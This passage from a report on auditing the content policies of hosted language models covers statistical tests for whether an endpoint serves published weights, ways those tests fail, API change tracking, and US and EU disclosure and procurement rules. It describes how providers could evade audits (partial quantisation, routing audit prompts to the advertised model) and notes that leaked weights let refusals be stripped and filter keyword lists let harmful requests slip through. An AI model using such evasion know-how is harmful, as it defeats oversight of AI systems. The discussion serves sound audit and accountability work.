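Later proposals combine access to the model with access to information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also proposes levels, but they grade how much assurance an assessment of a company's safety and security provides.

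These scales don't fit a content-policy audit of an open-weight model very well, because the auditor already has the highest level of model access but may have only the lowest level of information. Additional documents would help much more than further access to the model.

### Does the hosted product use the published weights?

Comparing the product with a local copy makes sense only if both run the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this that needs no access to the hosted service beyond its text output.

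1. The auditor chooses some prompts and collects several replies to each from the local copy and from the service, with the same settings.
2. For every two replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where the tokens match.
3. The auditor averages these counts and calculates

   D = (matches between two local replies) + (matches between two hosted replies) − 2 × (matches between a local and a hosted reply)

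4. To learn how large D gets by chance, the auditor repeats the calculation many times with local replies on both sides. If the real D is larger than nearly all of these, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

If two local replies match at 20 positions on average, two hosted replies at 20, and a local and a hosted reply at only 14, then D is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. If the mixed pairs also matched at 20 positions, D would be zero. (D is an estimate of a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy.)

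Gao and colleagues tested this on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test's median power (the share of real differences it detects) was 77.4 per cent against quantised models, which store their weights less precisely to save money, and watermarked models, which leave a hidden statistical mark in their text. Power was much lower when the only change was to 16-bit numbers, a common precision.

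The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. An auditor could therefore get a sign that a company had trained its hosted version further, even if the auditor didn't know what the training was about.

The researchers then checked 31 commercial endpoints (addresses through which customers query a hosted model) that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released. Replies from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

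### How the tests fail

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, had less success with the same test. On smaller models, it detected quantisation less than 20 per cent of the time. On larger ones, a provider could defeat it by using the quantised model for only some of the replies. When that share was 20 per cent, the test detected quantisation about 5 per cent of the time, which is also its false-alarm rate.

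A provider could also recognise audit questions and send only those to the advertised model. Asking the model its name is not a reliable check, because a system prompt can instruct a model to call itself Llama. Auditors also can't expect a service's replies to match a local copy's word for word. Cai and colleagues always took the most likely token, which should remove randomness, but none of the services they tried gave exactly the same replies to 100 questions as their local copies.

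Token probabilities are better evidence because they respond to small changes in the weights. But many services don't provide them, and differences in hardware and software can alter them slightly. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust option. Some processors can run a model in a sealed area and certify which code and weights they used. Running a model this way slowed output by less than 3 per cent in the researchers' test with 64 simultaneous requests. But the provider has to cooperate, and a certificate for the model would not cover a filter running elsewhere.

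Honest providers can also alter a model's replies by changing the sampling settings, penalising repetition or adding a system prompt. The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is designed to tolerate such changes. It measures how improbable each reply from the hosted endpoint is under the published model, adjusts for shifts that affect all the replies together, and counts the replies that remain very improbable. The endpoint fails if the count exceeds what the published model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

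With 200 requests, the test falsely flagged each of 26 ordinary endpoints in at most 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. Mei and colleagues then simulated providers that secretly sent 10 per cent of requests to another model. In 13 of 16 cases, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time. Two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, detected none when the researchers adapted them to allow for the same legitimate settings.

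The new test was worst at detecting when the advertised Qwen model had been replaced with its previous release. When the developer's own platform served that release and the replies were long, the test detected the substitution at most 7 per cent of the time, even with 400 requests. Successive Qwen releases differ considerably in how they treat political subjects, so a swap that is hard to detect could still change the content policy.

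### What a mismatch shows

Mei and colleagues also tested an endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt. Their test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with long ones. A mismatch can come from a system prompt, quantisation, fine-tuning, a watermark or a different model, and some of these have nothing to do with restricting content.

Matching outputs from the product and the local copy don't guarantee that the product is unfiltered either. Test prompts taken from Wikipedia passages about banks and films, for example, wouldn't trigger a filter for Tiananmen.

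An auditor can narrow the cause by running the comparison on both ordinary and suspect subjects. If the replies match on gardening but not on Tiananmen, the most likely explanation is a filter, a router or an instruction about that subject. If they differ on both, the cause is probably something general, such as quantisation. Running the local copy with the product's published system prompt would show whether the prompt is the cause.

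Resellers make it harder still for an auditor to know whose policy is being measured. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that advertised GPT-5 at the official price but returned replies with the statistical fingerprint of Zhipu's GLM-4-9B. An auditor who used that service could mistake Zhipu's content policy for OpenAI's.

If the developer has never released the weights, the auditor can only compare the product's current replies with its past ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so even a small change to the model can alter the output. It reports that this costs one-thirtieth as much as existing methods. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports detecting a change in Grok 4 between July and October 2025 and one in GPT-4o between June and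 December. Frequent checks of this kind might have caught an episode as short as Grok's in May 2025. Auditors would then have known when to repeat their political questions, though not what xAI had changed.

### What disclosure rules require

When US federal agencies buy a language model, they must now ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report biased output. These requirements come from OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office also known as M-26-04. The memorandum implements an executive order against "woke AI" and requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

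This minimum might not reveal a single restricted subject. An optional list is much more useful for a content-policy audit. An agency that wants more assurance may request:

- system prompts, particularly instructions for handling uncertain or disputed information
- the types of output that filters restrict
- changes made to comply with another government's rules, which would include training a model to pass China's tests of refusals and content
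- the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests
- controls that a reseller has added to another company's model.

The list covers system prompts and filters but doesn't mention routing. The documents go to the agency, and the memo doesn't require anyone to publish them. The memo also advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where possible. It will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

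The neutrality rule covers only judgements that a developer "intentionally" encodes, and it exempts those "readily accessible to the end user". A model that absorbed a slant from its training data might therefore comply with this rule, although it could still violate the requirement to be truthful. A partisan instruction might also be allowed if users can easily read it.

Lawfare, a legal publication, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and giving existing contracts a "free pass". The second criticism is a little too strong, because OMB tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and in any case before extending them. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) applied the memo to the department's purchasing.

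The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since written its own contract clause. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, under a draft of the clause a model "must not refuse" a task because of the vendor's discretionary policies, but the vendor did not have to retrain it. Banning only refusals could encourage vendors to make models deflect or omit information instead, as China's limit on refusals may.

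FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the version of the policy due to take effect on 19 October 2026. Vendors must use "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factual questions accurately. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. An agency could learn more from these tests than from vendors' documents, since it can check what the product does. GSA exempts fully open models from some rules on foreign control, but not models whose developers publish only the weights.

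The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to meet their transparency duties under EU law. Companies that sign it agree to fill in a standard form, which The Decoder reports covers the model's architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy use. The information on data could help an auditor investigate untaught material, but a company could describe all five without naming a subject its model avoids. The code also has a chapter on safety and security, but according to Commission guidance it is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models.

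### Secrecy and misuse

Developers have resisted giving auditors deeper access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who quote this claim, call it unsubstantiated. It is more plausible for checking overall performance than for finding the source of a restriction, which outputs alone often don't reveal.

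Trade secrets and theft are more serious concerns. Anyone who obtained a closed model's weights could easily remove its safety refusals, as Arditi and colleagues did with open models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors don't need their own copy. A developer can let them run any analysis through an interface that prevents copying the weights, or have them work in a secure room. Legal obligations can add protection, as they do for auditors in other industries.

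These concerns matter little when the developer has already published the model. The parts still secret are mostly in the serving stack, and disclosing a system prompt is rarely dangerous, as companies that publish theirs have shown. Disclosing a filter's keyword list is riskier, because people could use it to word harmful requests so that they get through. DeepSeek published its reviewer's instructions but withheld the keywords. A developer could go further and show the full list to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor could then publish the subjects the list covers without the exact terms.

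Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major complaints about an earlier draft of GSA's AI clause, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops that phrase, but *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some of those who had commented on the drafts still worried about how the clause would work in practice. In *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, the law firm Ward & Berry had objected to the ban on refusals, arguing that vendors can't easily separate or switch off safety behaviour that comes from training.

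A government could also misuse an audit to impose its own content policy. GSA's clause lets the government choose what to test for and suspend a model at any time, so a vendor may find it safest to train its model to give the answers officials prefer. Outsiders could check for this if the questions and scoring rules were published after each round of tests, rather than before, when developers could use them to train their models to pass.
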